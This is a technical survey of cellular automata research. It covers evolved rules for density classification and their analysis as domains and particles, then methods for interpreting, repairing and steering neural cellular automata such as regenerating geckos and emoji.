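For the three trained rules that Pajouheshgar and colleagues studied most closely, the equation has only one stable average at every noise level, yet all three retain memory in simulations. Two do so even when unbiased noise resets nearly a third of the cells at every step, and the other does so only when there is some noise. The calculation used every entry in the table, but it treated neighbours as independent and so ignored that minority cells cluster in patches.

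Single entries of the table explain little either. Pajouheshgar and colleagues flipped entries at random in the two more conventional rules, and it took roughly 50 flips or more before a rule was more likely than not to stop shrinking at least one of the two kinds of patch. They could, however, describe how the rules shrink patches. One rule wears them down into small triangles, and another squeezes them along a slanted line. These descriptions are about regions and their boundaries, and researchers had already made that kind of description precise in the 1990s for a simpler task.

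### The density classification task

The task uses a ring of cells, each 0 or 1. If more than half start as 1, every cell must become 1, and if fewer than half do, every cell must become 0. A few lines of ordinary code could do this by counting the 1s. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, uses a ring of 149 cells and a limit of 298 steps. Each cell sees only itself and three neighbours on each side, so a rule is a table of 2^7 = 128 outputs, one for each pattern of seven cells.

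The obvious rule sets each cell to the majority in its own neighbourhood. It scored zero over 10,000 random starts. Blocks of 1s and blocks of 0s form within a few steps, and then the boundaries between them stop moving.

Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state rule with a fixed neighbourhood identifies the majority correctly on rings of every size. Any row is also a possible starting row, so a perfect rule can never let the majority change sides, even for one step. A large ring can have one long block of 1s and, spread widely among the remaining 0s, enough isolated 1s to outweigh any change at the ends of the block. If the isolated 1s vanished in the next step, a ring with a slight majority of 1s would lose it. If each became two or more 1s, a ring with a slight majority of 0s would lose that. So an isolated 1 must become exactly one 1. But then a ring that starts with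 a single 1 will always have a single 1 and never reach all 0s.

The proof applies only to methods that use a single deterministic rule. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* shows that running rule 184 for half the time and then rule 232 classifies every case correctly, though something outside the cells has to count the steps and switch rules. According to *Density Classification with Non-Unitary Quantum Cellular Automata* (2024), Nazim Fatès exceeded 90% accuracy with a random mixture of a traffic rule and a majority rule.

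Crutchfield and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution, to see what a search would find. Each run began with 100 random tables. In every generation, the algorithm scored the tables on 100 starting rows, kept the best 20, and replaced the other 80 by splicing pairs of the best together and flipping a few entries. After 100 generations, they tested the winning tables on 10,000 harder rows, in which each cell was 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the numbers of 0s and 1s were usually close.

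Of 300 runs, 11 produced rules that nearly always give the same answer. Another 280 produced rules that spread long blocks. A typical one turns the ring to all 1s unless the starting row contains about eight adjacent 0s, in which case the 0s take over. Only nine runs produced rules that compare the sizes of whole regions. The table gives the accuracy of one rule from each of the first two groups and two from the third, named here after the patterns they make. Its last row shows the best rule Crutchfield and colleagues knew of, which came from another group's search.

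| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Block-spreading rule | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Checkerboard rule | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Striped rule | 76.6% | 68.7% | 64.1% |
| Best from another search | 86.3% | 82.2% | 80.4% |

Anyone who knows how the block-spreading rule works can predict that its performance will collapse on larger rings. Eight 0s in a row suggest a majority of 0s on a short ring, but a long ring will usually contain such a run by chance. The rule's score of about 90% on the easier rows used in the search gave little warning of this.

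### Domains and particles

To explain the rules that compare regions, James Crutchfield and colleagues used *computational mechanics*, a set of methods that he and James Hanson had adapted to cellular automata. The first step is to find *domains*. A domain is a repeating pattern, possibly with some random cells, that can fill a region of any size and that the rule always turns into the same kind of pattern. The checkerboard rule has three domains: all 0s, all 1s, and alternating 0s and 1s.

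A small program then reads along each row and blanks out every cell that fits a domain. Thin walls between domains are all that remain. Each kind of wall moves at a constant speed, so Crutchfield and colleagues call them *particles*. These are the checkerboard rule's walls:

| Left of the wall | Right of the wall | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1s | 0s | none |
| 0s | 1s | splits at once into the next two |
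| 0s | checkerboard | 1 cell left per step |
| checkerboard | 1s | 1 cell right per step |
| 1s | checkerboard | 3 cells right per step |
| checkerboard | 0s | 3 cells left per step |

Suppose the ring has settled into one block of 85 ones and one block of 64 zeros. Reading from left to right, the wall where 1s change to 0s stays still. At the other boundary, where 0s change to 1s, a checkerboard forms and grows by one cell per step at each end, replacing the 0s on its left and the 1s on its right. After 64 steps the 0s are gone and the checkerboard's left edge hits the stationary wall. The collision produces a wall between 1s and checkerboard that moves right at three cells per step. The checkerboard is now 128 cells wide and its right edge is still moving away at one cell per step, so the new wall reaches that edge after another 64 steps. The two walls cancel at step 128, leaving the whole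 ring as 1s, which is the correct answer.

The rule uses a race to compare two lengths. On a ring with many blocks, similar races run in parallel, and the surviving blocks then compete over longer distances.

The races also explain the rule's mistakes. Sometimes the majority is lost before any domains have formed. In one run that started with 48% ones, the ring settled into 65 cells of 1s and 44 of 0s, so the race went to the 1s, which was correct for those lengths but wrong for the starting ring. In other runs the blocks have the right total lengths, but regions of the other state surround small blocks of the majority state and cut them off. This second fault becomes more common as rings get longer, which is why the checkerboard rule's accuracy falls.

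The striped rule's walls also race to close in on blocks of 1s and 0s, but they move at one cell per step on a block of 1s and only half a cell per step on a block of 0s. Crutchfield and colleagues show a ring that settled into 85 ones and 64 zeros. The 1s disappeared first, and the ring became all 0s. This bias is plain from the speeds of the two rules' particles, but nobody would find it by comparing their 128-entry tables.

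Particles can also be used in proofs. In *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata*, Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield proved a limit on how many different results a collision can have, based on how much information the colliding particles store.

### Testing the particle model

To test whether a catalogue of walls does more than describe the patterns, Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1996), in *Embedded-Particle Computation in Evolved Cellular Automata*, built a model that uses only particles and not the rule table. It starts when the ring first consists entirely of domains and walls. The model places particles around a ring in the proportions measured in real runs, moves each at its listed speed, and replaces colliding pairs with the listed result until no particles remain or time runs out. If the particles account for the automaton's computation, the model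 should be right about as often as the automaton.

For their best density rule, a close relative of the checkerboard rule, the model predicted an accuracy of 59.0%, but the true figure was 77.0%. The model was wrong because it scattered the particles at random, which destroyed the distances between them. Those distances are the block lengths that the rule compares.

Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998), in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, corrected this by generating each starting row cell by cell, using measured probabilities of staying in a domain or crossing into another. Their model still assumes that particles have no width, collide only in pairs, and do so instantly. When a collision can have more than one result, the model picks one at random according to the measured frequencies. For the same density rule, the model now predicted 76.9%.

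They tested ten rules, five for density classification and five for a synchronisation task, in which the whole ring must end up alternating between all 0s and all 1s. The worst relative error was 7.6%, for a density rule with a predicted accuracy of 74.5% and a measured one of 69.2%. The best synchronisation rule never failed, but its model predicted a success rate of only 96.0%. Part of that gap arose because the model sometimes settled into a zigzag pattern that repeats every four cells. That pattern can't fit around a ring of 149 cells, since 149 isn't divisible by four.

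This is a strong result for an interpretation because the predictions are numerical and could have failed, as the 1996 one did, and the errors point to particular simplifications. But the model predicts how often a rule succeeds on random starts, not what happens from a given start. It also skips the early steps, in which the checkerboard rule makes some of its mistakes, and takes their outcome from 10,000 real runs. The improvement came after a failure on the same rule, and all the tests used rings of 149 cells.

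Interventions also provide some evidence. Crutchfield and colleagues traced the checkerboard rule's ancestors through the genetic algorithm. Changing the outputs for 0101010 and 1010101 stops the checkerboard from spreading. In an ancestor from generation 8, accuracy was 50% with or without this change. In one from generation 17, the change reduced accuracy from 59.5% to 54%. The checkerboard had therefore appeared before it had any use, and later rules came to depend on it. A list of patterns alone could not have distinguished the two ancestors, because both produce checkerboards.

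### Beyond two-state cells

The particle method requires that cells have a small number of distinct states and that domains be regular enough for a program to recognise. The domains don't have to be visible. Under rule 18, a cell becomes 1 only if it is 0 and exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. The rows look random, but over most of a row every second cell is 0, while the cells between can be 0 or 1. The walls are places where this alternation shifts by one cell. They wander randomly and vanish in pairs when they meet. This is a useful summary of a rule that would otherwise be classed simply as chaotic, though it doesn't predict where any one wall will go.

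In *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, Rupe and Crutchfield (2018) developed a version that needs only recordings. For each cell at each step, it collects the *past lightcone*, which is the cell's present state and all earlier states that could have influenced it. It gives two pasts the same label if the same futures follow them with the same probabilities. Inside a domain, the labels repeat regularly across space and time, and a particle is a small region where the repetition breaks. On elementary rules, the results closely matched those of the older method.

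The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of possible pasts. With two states and nearest neighbours on a row, a past lightcone reaching back two steps has 9 cells and 512 possible contents. On a two-dimensional grid with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, it has 35 cells and about 34 billion possible contents. Real-valued cells make this harder, because two pasts will almost never be identical. *Towards Unsupervised Segmentation of Extreme Weather Events* (2019) applies the method to fluid flows by first sorting the values into discrete categories. *DisCo* (2019), which aims to find storms in climate data, spreads the computation over many processors. The values in Lenia or an NCA could also be sorted into categories, but somebody would have to choose the categories, and a coarse choice could merge values that the rule treats differently. With 16 channels per cell, even two categories per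 channel give 65,536 cell states.

An NCA trained on density classification shows how much is still missing. *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* (Singh, 2026) trained a rule of about 2,200 parameters on rings of 50 cells. Each cell has one channel for its current vote and seven hidden channels, and reads only its two immediate neighbours. The starting rows excluded near-ties, so the rule's accuracy isn't comparable with that of the evolved rules.

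Singh then scrambled the signals passing in both directions between one part of the ring and the rest. The cells took longer to agree, and disagreement lingered around the boundary between the two parts. For a two-dimensional version, Singh compared this behaviour to the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up, with the boundary acting as a defect. Singh offers the comparison as "an interpretive lens rather than a formal equivalence". The comparison uses only the votes, so it does not describe what the hidden channels carry from cell to cell. It also does not provide a catalogue of walls and collisions from which to predict the rule's accuracy.

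## Mapping what a neural rule has learned

Anyone running a typical NCA can record everything it does, even though nobody can list its domains and walls as they would for a two-state rule. *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata* (Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues, 2026) uses such recordings to map the states an NCA settles into and the routes between them. Its main example, taken from *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals* (Stovold, 2023), is a gecko that switches between green and blue when one cell receives a brief signal. A single trained rule produces both colours.

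### From a recording to a map

Stovold and colleagues first ran the gecko for 20,000 steps on a 60 × 60 grid with 17 channels per cell. They sent the signal every 150 steps, each time at a slightly different place, and saved the whole grid at every step. They treated the 60 × 60 × 17 = 61,200 numbers in each saved grid as the coordinates of a single point, so a run is a path through a space of 61,200 dimensions. If the automaton settles, the path ends in a small region, and if it repeats itself, the path returns to where it has already been.

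The next step replaces the 61,200 numbers with two or three that can be plotted. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the straight direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Keeping the first two directions gives a flat map, like a shadow. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Here that layer holds two numbers, which give the point's position on the map. An autoencoder can unfold curved shapes that PCA would press together.

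Either kind of map can mislead. If the gecko's hidden channels were slightly different each time it turned green again, its path would be a coil, but a flat map could show it as a closed loop, just as a coiled spring looks like a circle from one end.

*Persistent homology* tests for loops using the original points. It joins every pair of points that lie within a distance r of each other, fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined, and tracks the loops that appear and disappear as r increases. With twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, a loop appears at r = 0.52, when each point joins its two neighbours, and lasts until r = 1.73, when the triangles cover the hole. Loops produced by noise vanish almost as soon as they appear, so a loop that lasts over such a wide range probably reflects the real shape of the data.

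The method also counts separate pieces and enclosed hollows. One piece with one loop suggests a ring, and one piece with a hollow but no loops suggests a sphere. Two loops and a hollow suggest a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

### The green and blue gecko

Stovold and colleagues mapped the gecko's rule at four points in its training. After 1,000 and 2,000 epochs (rounds of training), the path led from the seed to a green gecko and then to a blue one, with no way back. After 4,000 and 10,000 epochs, it also led from blue back to green. Persistent homology found one large, lasting loop at these two later stages and none at the earlier ones. The training error had changed its behaviour at around 3,500 to 4,000 epochs and, judging by the maps, the rule had probably gained the ability to turn the gecko green again.

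They had good reason to check that the path really closes. In Stovold's early attempts, a pattern turned from green to red and back to green, then stopped responding to signals. The second green pattern looked like the first but must have differed from it in the hidden channels.

The loop rules out a large difference between successive green geckos, but not a small one. If 500 cells each change one colour channel by 0.5, the green and blue grids are √500 × 0.5 ≈ 11 apart. If the green state drifted by 0.05 on every round trip, it would move by only about 3 over the 66 round trips in 20,000 steps. The path would then be a tightly wound coil, and persistent homology would find one lasting loop in it, as it would in a ring. Measuring the distance between successive green grids would test for drift more directly.

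The loop is an interpretation that describes a recorded run well. It also supports the simple prediction that the gecko will keep responding to signals after the recording ends.

### Healing into the wrong attractor

To see how the gecko recovers from damage, Stovold and colleagues set the cells in the middle of the grid to zero at step 600, while the gecko was blue. The body grew back green and, without further signals, stayed green until the end of the run. Persistent homology, the test that had confirmed the colour cycle, still found one loop, because the path of the recovery was a branch attached to the ring and didn't form another loop. The test therefore could not detect the colour error.

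To explain it, they mapped the flow between the two attractors. They chose positions across the PCA map, converted each one into a full grid, ran the NCA for a few steps, and marked where the result fell on the map. The flow leads to the green attractor from positions towards the top of the map and to the blue one from positions towards the bottom. On this account, the damage moved the grid from the blue attractor's basin into the green one's, and normal healing then took it to the green attractor.

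The explanation is plausible, but two coordinates leave out a lot. A grid rebuilt from them is a blend of recorded grids and may not resemble a gecko with a hole in it. Two damaged grids could also share a position on the map but heal to different colours. Stovold and colleagues write that a push towards the top "will always go towards the green attractor", but both of their damage runs use the same cut at the same step. A proper test would be to make many different cuts, predict the final colour from each damaged grid's position, and then run the NCA. This would take little computing and could move the flow map from the lowest grade of interpretation to the highest.

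In the second damage run, signals continued to arrive every 150 steps. The gecko had not finished healing when the next signal came, so its path spiralled between the two colours and persistent homology detected several loops. A damaged pattern is therefore likely to respond to signals differently from a settled one.

An earlier experiment by Stovold suggests why healing can lose information. One rule grew 16 different geckos, and four numbers in the seed cell determined which of the four legs would grow. A four-legged gecko that lost a leg should grow it back if every cell kept a copy of those numbers, but it might heal as a three-legged gecko if the body shape served as the memory. Stovold cut legs off fully grown four-legged geckos. The wounds closed within 40 to 50 steps, but often left a different gecko from the original. The experiment is small, but cutting off legs was a good way to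 test the two explanations, and the result favours body shape as the memory.

### Geckos that look the same but are not

Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, found a similar problem that is harder to notice than a wrong colour. They trained three green geckos that differed only in their random initial weights, and switched off the random update mask. After thousands of steps, each gecko still moved through a small repeating or nearly repeating cycle, so none had reached a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Researchers have often assumed that finished patterns of this kind are fixed points. The first gecko's cycle was about 0.016 across, measured over the whole grid, which is far too small to see on a screen.

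Kvalsund and Stovold also estimated each gecko's largest *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which a tiny disturbance grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative). The three values were 0.0, −0.005 and −0.009, so they found no sign of chaos. When they added a little random noise to the first and third geckos, both returned to their original cycles.

Large circular cuts sometimes left the grid in a second cycle, even though the visible gecko always recovered. For the first gecko, the centre of the new cycle was 0.6 from the centre of the old one, compared with 0.0009 after a cut from which it recovered fully. For the third, the distances were 1.7 and 0.004. Kvalsund and Stovold could not tell whether the second cycles are separate attractors or long-lasting behaviour within the original basin.

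All these geckos would pass a repair test that compares only pictures. The hidden difference may be harmless, but Stovold's green pattern, which stopped responding to signals, shows that such differences can be harmful. An experimenter could check by damaging or signalling the same gecko in both cycles and comparing the results. Measuring stability under tiny disturbances can't replace this test, because such disturbances grew in some of Zuo and colleagues' self-repairing rules and shrank in others.

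### The view from single cells

The gecko recording can also be read one cell at a time, with each cell's 17 numbers as one point. The 20,000 grids contain 72 million cells, many of them empty. Stovold and colleagues used an autoencoder to map a sample of one million living cells. They saw many clumps, whereas the whole grids had given two attractors joined in a loop. Each clump seems to be a state in which a cell can settle, and a cell's neighbours determine which one it reaches. They attribute this difference to training, which compares the whole picture with a target and so favours simple behaviour only at the level of the whole picture.

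To find out what distinguishes the clumps, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network whose middle layer is wider than its input. Training penalises it for using many of that layer's units, called features, at once. Researchers apply sparse autoencoders to large language models because single features often correspond to something recognisable. The one for the gecko had 1,088 features, 64 for each channel, and reconstructed cell states with an error below 10^-6 using 5 to 8 features per cell. Only about 10% of the features, roughly a hundred, were ever used.

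Stovold and colleagues then averaged the features over all living cells in each frame and drew a PCA map of the averages. The cycle between green and blue reappeared, although the sparse autoencoder had received only separate cells. This connects the features of single cells to the behaviour of the whole grid. But averaging the 17 original channels might produce much the same cycle, because green and blue cells differ in their colour channels. Comparing the two averages would show whether the features add anything.

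For now, the features describe the gecko but don't explain it. An explanation would require working out what a feature represents, such as the edge of a leg, and then showing that adding or removing that feature in living cells changes the gecko as expected.

### Textures, Haeckel patterns and crowds

The same tools were much less informative on other NCAs. One NCA produces an interlaced texture on a 192 × 192 grid with 12 channels. Its sparse autoencoder had 12 active features, which amounts to rediscovering the channels. Another, the Haeckel NCA, has 24 channels and produces more complex, less regular patterns. Its sparse autoencoder collapsed to two features, both related to colour.

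Stovold and colleagues attribute this to the number of channels. They suggest that the texture needs all 12 of its channels, that the Haeckel NCA fills its spare ones with redundant colour information, and that the gecko falls usefully in between. But the three automata also perform different tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of channel number. Training the same gecko with 12, 17 and 24 channels would be a fairer test.

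Persistent homology had trouble with the texture too. It becomes slow on large datasets, so Stovold and colleagues had to work with samples. The full grid provides about 737,000 cell states over 20 steps, and a sample of 0.136% of them showed no clear structure. They then sampled 12.5% of the 8,000 states in a 20 × 20 window and found at least two lasting loops and a hollow, which suggests a torus. Both samples contain about 1,000 points, so the window was sampled far more densely. An analyst who had tried only the full grid might have concluded that the texture had no such structure.

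Looking at a regular texture through a small window makes sense because its parts should be much alike. The Haeckel patterns are less regular, and the same difficulties were worse with them.

Several geckos on one grid cause a different problem. Each behaves as it would alone, but a map of whole grids has to include every combination of their states. If ten geckos can each independently be one of two colours, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Two independent loops form a torus, three form its three-dimensional counterpart, and persistent homology needs a great deal of computation to find features of higher dimension than hollows. It would be better to cut out each gecko and map it separately, provided that someone can tell where one ends and the next begins.

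### What hidden channels encode

A more direct approach is to examine what each hidden channel holds. In *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation*, Sato, Masumori and Ikegami (2026) followed the growth of 48 trained NCAs, with eight random seeds for each combination of three pictures and two update rates. Between about steps 8 and 16, the channels began to form groups with similar spatial patterns, and the groups had mostly settled by steps 32 to 64. Which channels belonged together varied even among rules trained on the same picture at the same update rate, so a label that fits channel 7 in one rule trained to grow a lizard may be wrong for channel 7 in another.

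Sato and colleagues also found that cell states in mature patterns varied in only about three to six independent ways, even though each cell has 16 channels. The estimate for random data was about 12. They then grouped similar states into "cell types", many of which occupied connected regions of the body. The number of types fell from over 1,500 at the strictest setting for how similar two states must be to count as neighbours to fewer than 50 at the loosest, so an NCA has no single correct number of cell types. These findings are all descriptions of the cell states, though the low dimension gives some hope for simpler descriptions.

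Guichard and Nichele (2026), in *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels*, moved hidden states from one NCA to another. Their NCAs classify handwritten digits and have about 9,800 parameters each. In each cell, one channel holds the image, ten hold votes for the digits 0 to 9, and five are hidden. The votes become nearly uniform across the grid, while the hidden channels vary strongly from place to place. They report that one hidden channel marks edges and another marks where strokes cross, and that both look much the same when the digit is half the size.

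They also conclude that the five channels have non-overlapping roles, because the average similarity between pairs of channels is close to zero. This is weak evidence, because if some of the ten pairs are very similar and others are nearly opposite, the average can be zero even though the channels overlap heavily.

The transfer experiment used a fully trained "teacher" and a "student" that learned from only a few examples of each digit. Guichard and Nichele copied the teacher's five hidden channels into the student at its first step. In one version, they stopped copying halfway through training, and the student classified the test digits alone. It reached 80% accuracy with between three and four examples per digit, slightly fewer than the four or so needed by an NCA without a teacher. When the copying continued during testing, the student did far better than any of the other models. But that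 comparison is not like for like, because the teacher had trained on many more images and was still contributing to the classification.

The most informative version of the experiment used a teacher trained only on the digits 0 to 5. Its hidden channels still helped a student learn all ten digits. Templates of the first six digits should have been of little use for 6 to 9, so the result supports the claim that the channels hold general features such as edges and crossings. Accuracy on 6 to 9 alone would be the clearest measure, because the teacher was already trained on the other six.

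This is a prediction about unseen cases, the second grade of interpretation. The experiment replaced all five channels together, so it does not confirm the label on any one of them. If a channel marks crossings, erasing it should harm recognition of 4s and 8s more than recognition of 0s and 1s.

### Interpretations tested by intervention

Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, tested a claim about hidden channels by interfering with them. In eight trained lizards, the hidden channels continued to fluctuate long after the picture had settled. The fluctuations also occurred with the random update mask switched off, so the mask could not be their only cause. The average change was about 10^-4 per step, but it was about a hundred times larger in the ten most active cells.

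Masumori and colleagues suspected that these fluctuations help with repair. They erased part of the lizard and, while it healed, blocked small changes, but not larger ones, in cells beyond a certain distance. Recovery was significantly worse, even though most cells were within that distance and could update freely. Small changes in a minority of distant cells therefore contribute to the repair.

That result comes from an intervention, but it doesn't quite show that the *fluctuations* matter, because the block stops every small change, including any faint signal that the damage sets off. Replacing the natural changes with random ones of the same size would help separate the effect of the fluctuations from that of the damage signal. Masumori and colleagues also measured *transfer entropy*, which is how much one cell's past improves a prediction of another cell's next state. It was directed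 inwards near the wound and outwards further away. They present this as a description of the repair, not as evidence of cause and effect.

The most extensive intervention tests concern the rule's weights. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, trained about 25,000 NCAs to grow different emoji. All of them share one set of base weights, W₀, and each adds its own adjustment, ΔW. The researchers looked for a direction D in the space of weights that changes the same feature in any of the pictures:

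W = W₀ + ΔW + βD

The number β sets how far to move along D. When Hartl and colleagues applied PCA to all the adjustments, the first two directions correlated with the width and height of the pictures, at −0.71 and −0.73. A correlation only describes the collection, so they tested this interpretation by adding the directions to the weights of an NCA that grows a cowboy hat. One direction squeezed the hat horizontally and the other vertically, as predicted.

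Further directions came from subtracting averages. One was the difference between emoji in a black-outlined style and all the others, and adding it gave other pictures a dark outline. Another was the difference between pictures made of two symmetrical parts and the rest. When β was above about 2, this direction split a single pattern in two, and the reverse direction joined split patterns, sometimes with a loss of detail.

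These directions reach the highest grade of interpretation, but they have side effects. The width and height directions also changed brightness, and the outline direction shrank the pictures. An operator would need to measure these effects before relying on any of the directions.

Very different changes to the weights can also have the same visible effect, so finding a direction that works doesn't identify the only mechanism, or even the main one. Hartl and colleagues separately trained two directions to stretch and shrink a picture of a fish. Those directions also resized a lizard and a fire extinguisher without further training. Yet they were almost at right angles to the width and height directions found by PCA, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

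The shared base weights are essential because two NCAs trained separately can store the same function in different hidden units, so a direction found in one may have no meaningful effect in the other. Even with a shared base, Hartl and colleagues did not find a general direction that adds regeneration to rules that lack it. Width and outline are visible in a finished picture, but regeneration depends on what the rule does when it starts from a damaged state.

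## Choosing or training a rule to behave as wanted

Hartl and colleagues tried twice to give regeneration to rules that lacked it. They first used damaged patterns to train a small adjustment to the weights of a finished rule, but the rule became hardly any better at repair. They then trained a new adjustment to the shared base weights, with damage from the start, and this rule repaired its picture better than the ordinary rule for the same picture. But adding the difference between the two adjustments to a rule for another picture mostly broke that rule. For now, anyone who wants a pattern to repair itself has to train for it, usually with a procedure from 2020.

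### Growing, persisting and regenerating

*Growing Neural Cellular Automata* describes three training regimes. The simplest starts from a seed, runs the rule for T steps, and calculates the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

L = Σ (x(T) − y)²

The sum covers the red, green, blue and alpha values of every cell. x(T) is a value at step T and y is the same value in the target picture, so a value of 0.9 where the target has 1 adds 0.01. Training works backwards through all T steps to find how each parameter affected the loss, then changes the parameters slightly. T is a new random number between 64 and 96 each time, so the picture has to last across that range of steps.

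The loss leaves out the hidden channels and everything after step T. When Mordvintsev and colleagues ran the trained rules beyond step T, some patterns died out, some kept growing, and others stayed almost unchanged.

Memory limits the obvious remedy, longer training runs, because the computer must store every step to work backwards through them. On the 64 × 64 training grid, the network's 128 intermediate values per cell come to about 50 million numbers over 96 steps. A run of 1,000 steps would require storing more than ten times as many.

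Mordvintsev and colleagues avoided this problem in their second regime by keeping a pool of 1,024 grids, all seeds at first. Each training step draws 32 grids, replaces the one furthest from the target with a fresh seed, runs the rule for 64 to 96 steps from each, and puts the results back. The rule must therefore preserve patterns that it made earlier as well as grow new ones. Because one grid in 32 starts again from a seed, a pattern goes through 32 runs on average, or about 2,500 steps of the rule, before a seed replaces it, although no single calculation reaches back further than 96 steps. Early in training, the pool contains many misshapen patterns, so the rule learns to correct those too.

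A pattern that lasts may not recover from damage. Mordvintsev and colleagues removed halves and central squares from patterns grown by three rules trained with the same settings, and the rules reacted quite differently. The lizard pattern regrew well although its training had included no damage. But the training had not ruled out runaway growth, collapse or no reaction.

The third regime therefore adds damage. It draws eight grids, replaces the worst with a seed, and erases a random circle from each of the three best. This is meant to widen the target's basin, so that a greater number of damaged grids lead back to the picture. The 2026 comparison by Zuo and colleagues supports this approach, since only the rules trained with damage were good at repair.

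None of the training regimes controls what the hidden channels do once the picture is finished. Kvalsund and Stovold trained with both the pool and damage, but their geckos still had small cycles in the hidden channels. In two of the three geckos, the cycling seemed to combine three or four rhythms that never exactly realign. In the gecko whose training they followed, the cycling had appeared by about epoch 2,000.

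A designer could add a penalty for such motion, but it might do harm. Masumori and colleagues found that blocking small changes made the lizards in their experiment heal worse. They also cite an older idea, homeochaos, in which weak chaos spread over many variables helps keep a system stable.

### Two patterns on one grid

In all three regimes, each pattern grows alone. If two of them grow close together, their outlines can break down and sprout tumour-like growths. Stovold (2025), in *Identity Increases Stability of Neural Cellular Automata*, tried to prevent this with an extra "identity" channel. Stovold trained three rules to grow the same gecko:

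- The control rule had the extra channel but could use it in any way.
- The single-value rule had to hold the value 1 there in every living cell.
- The copying rule had to give every living cell the value in the seed, which was 0, 0.5 or 1 during training.

Stovold then grew pairs of geckos for 1,000 steps, testing each rule with 560 combinations of distance, vertical position and delay between the two seeds. The control rule's errors varied much more than those of the other rules, except when the seeds were 18 cells apart and the geckos rarely touched. At the closest distance, 6 cells, the overall difference between the control and the single-value rule was not statistically significant.

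The reason for the improvement is still unknown. Stovold had hoped that different identities would help the geckos distinguish themselves from their neighbours, but both geckos had the same value in these tests, so that can't be the reason.

Some geckos also moved out of each other's way, which training had never included. In two examples with the copying rule, the second gecko moved after about 175 steps in one and 350 in the other. This made the rule look worse, because Stovold measured error against a picture of both geckos in their original places. One real fault of the copying rule was that geckos with a seed value of 0 broke up more often than the others, even though training included that value. Stovold suspects the cause was training the network to output zeros, or making the rule learn several attractors that were too close together.

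The experiment's main weakness is that it tested only one trained network of each kind. Kvalsund and Stovold's three geckos show that random initial weights alone can change how a rule behaves. Some of the difference between Stovold's three rules could therefore be luck. Training each kind ten times would remove that possibility, which testing 560 placements does not.

### Signals and goals

In 2023, Stovold added controls to the seed cell so that an operator could adjust the picture a rule grows. One rule grew a small heart if a hidden channel of the seed held 0 and a large heart if it held 1. When the channel held 0.5, a value never used in training, the rule grew a medium heart. However, a rule trained in the same way on upright and rotated hearts could not grow one at an angle in between.

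Another rule grew hearts and geckos in red, green or blue, using four channels of the seed. Turning on two colours at once did not blend them properly. Green and blue together gave a purple gecko, and such mixtures were less stable than the trained colours.

Stovold trained the six-picture rule without a pool, and its patterns became unreliable after the 200 steps covered by training. They fell apart, grew other patterns or changed into other patterns. One blue heart grew a green heart and then turned red. Training one rule to produce several pictures makes it more useful, but also gives it more wrong pictures to produce.

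Information in the seed can also get lost, as it did in the geckos that regrew the wrong legs. Stovold tried training every cell to keep its own copy of the seed's instructions. This rule trained faster but seemed to produce less stable patterns.

To signal patterns after they had grown, Stovold added a channel that the rule could read but not change. A signal sets this channel to 1 in one cell for one step. During training, patterns in the pool received signals instead of damage, and each signal switched the pattern's target to the other colour. The early rules that stopped responding after switching to the other colour and back had not received enough repeated signals. Once Stovold sent further signals to patterns that came back from the pool, the rule kept switching, for up to 28 signals in an informal test. Training also varied the signal's position slightly. Signals a little outside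 the training area usually worked more slowly, and signals far outside it had no effect.

Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022), in *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, sent instructions to the whole pattern continuously. A small network called a goal encoder converts the operator's choice, such as "left", into a list of numbers, which the automaton adds to the hidden channels of every living cell at every step. The encoder and the rule are trained together. One of these rules could turn any of ten emoji into any other.

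Another experiment controlled a salamander with five goals: up, down, left, right and stay. The encoder had only 160 numbers, 32 for each goal. The training targets showed the salamander at four increasing distances, moved one cell for every eight steps. The model was trained on a 64 × 64 grid. A person then steered the salamander along new routes on a 192 × 192 grid for thousands of steps, and it did not fall apart.

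This is a good example of control outside the training conditions, but the new conditions were not very different. Each direction had been used in training, and only the order of the directions and the size of the grid were new. Cells receive information only from their neighbours, so a larger grid makes no difference unless the pattern gets near an edge.

Sudhakaran and colleagues also tested what happens when some cells skip their updates, which had never happened in this rule's training. When each cell had a 75% chance of updating, the salamander still moved and roughly kept its shape. At 25% to 50%, it lost some of its shape and moved only slightly. Sudhakaran and colleagues present this as robustness to missing goal information. But cells that skipped an update missed the whole update, so the test cannot show what would happen if they missed only the goal information.

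### Controls in the weights or the starting state

Hartl and colleagues trained size controls that change the rule's weights instead of the cell states. Each control is a *rank-one* change, meaning that the changes to a table of weights are the product of one column of numbers and one row. In a layer with 96 inputs and 96 outputs, 192 numbers therefore set all 9,216 changes. The output layer needs another 128, so one control has 320 numbers, or 2.6% of the rule's parameter count.

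The strength of a control depends on the size the operator wants:

β = β₀ log(s / s₀)

Here s is the new width or height, s₀ is the original 37 cells, and β₀ is a constant. At the original size, β is 0 and the weights don't change. Doubling and halving the size require equal changes in opposite directions.

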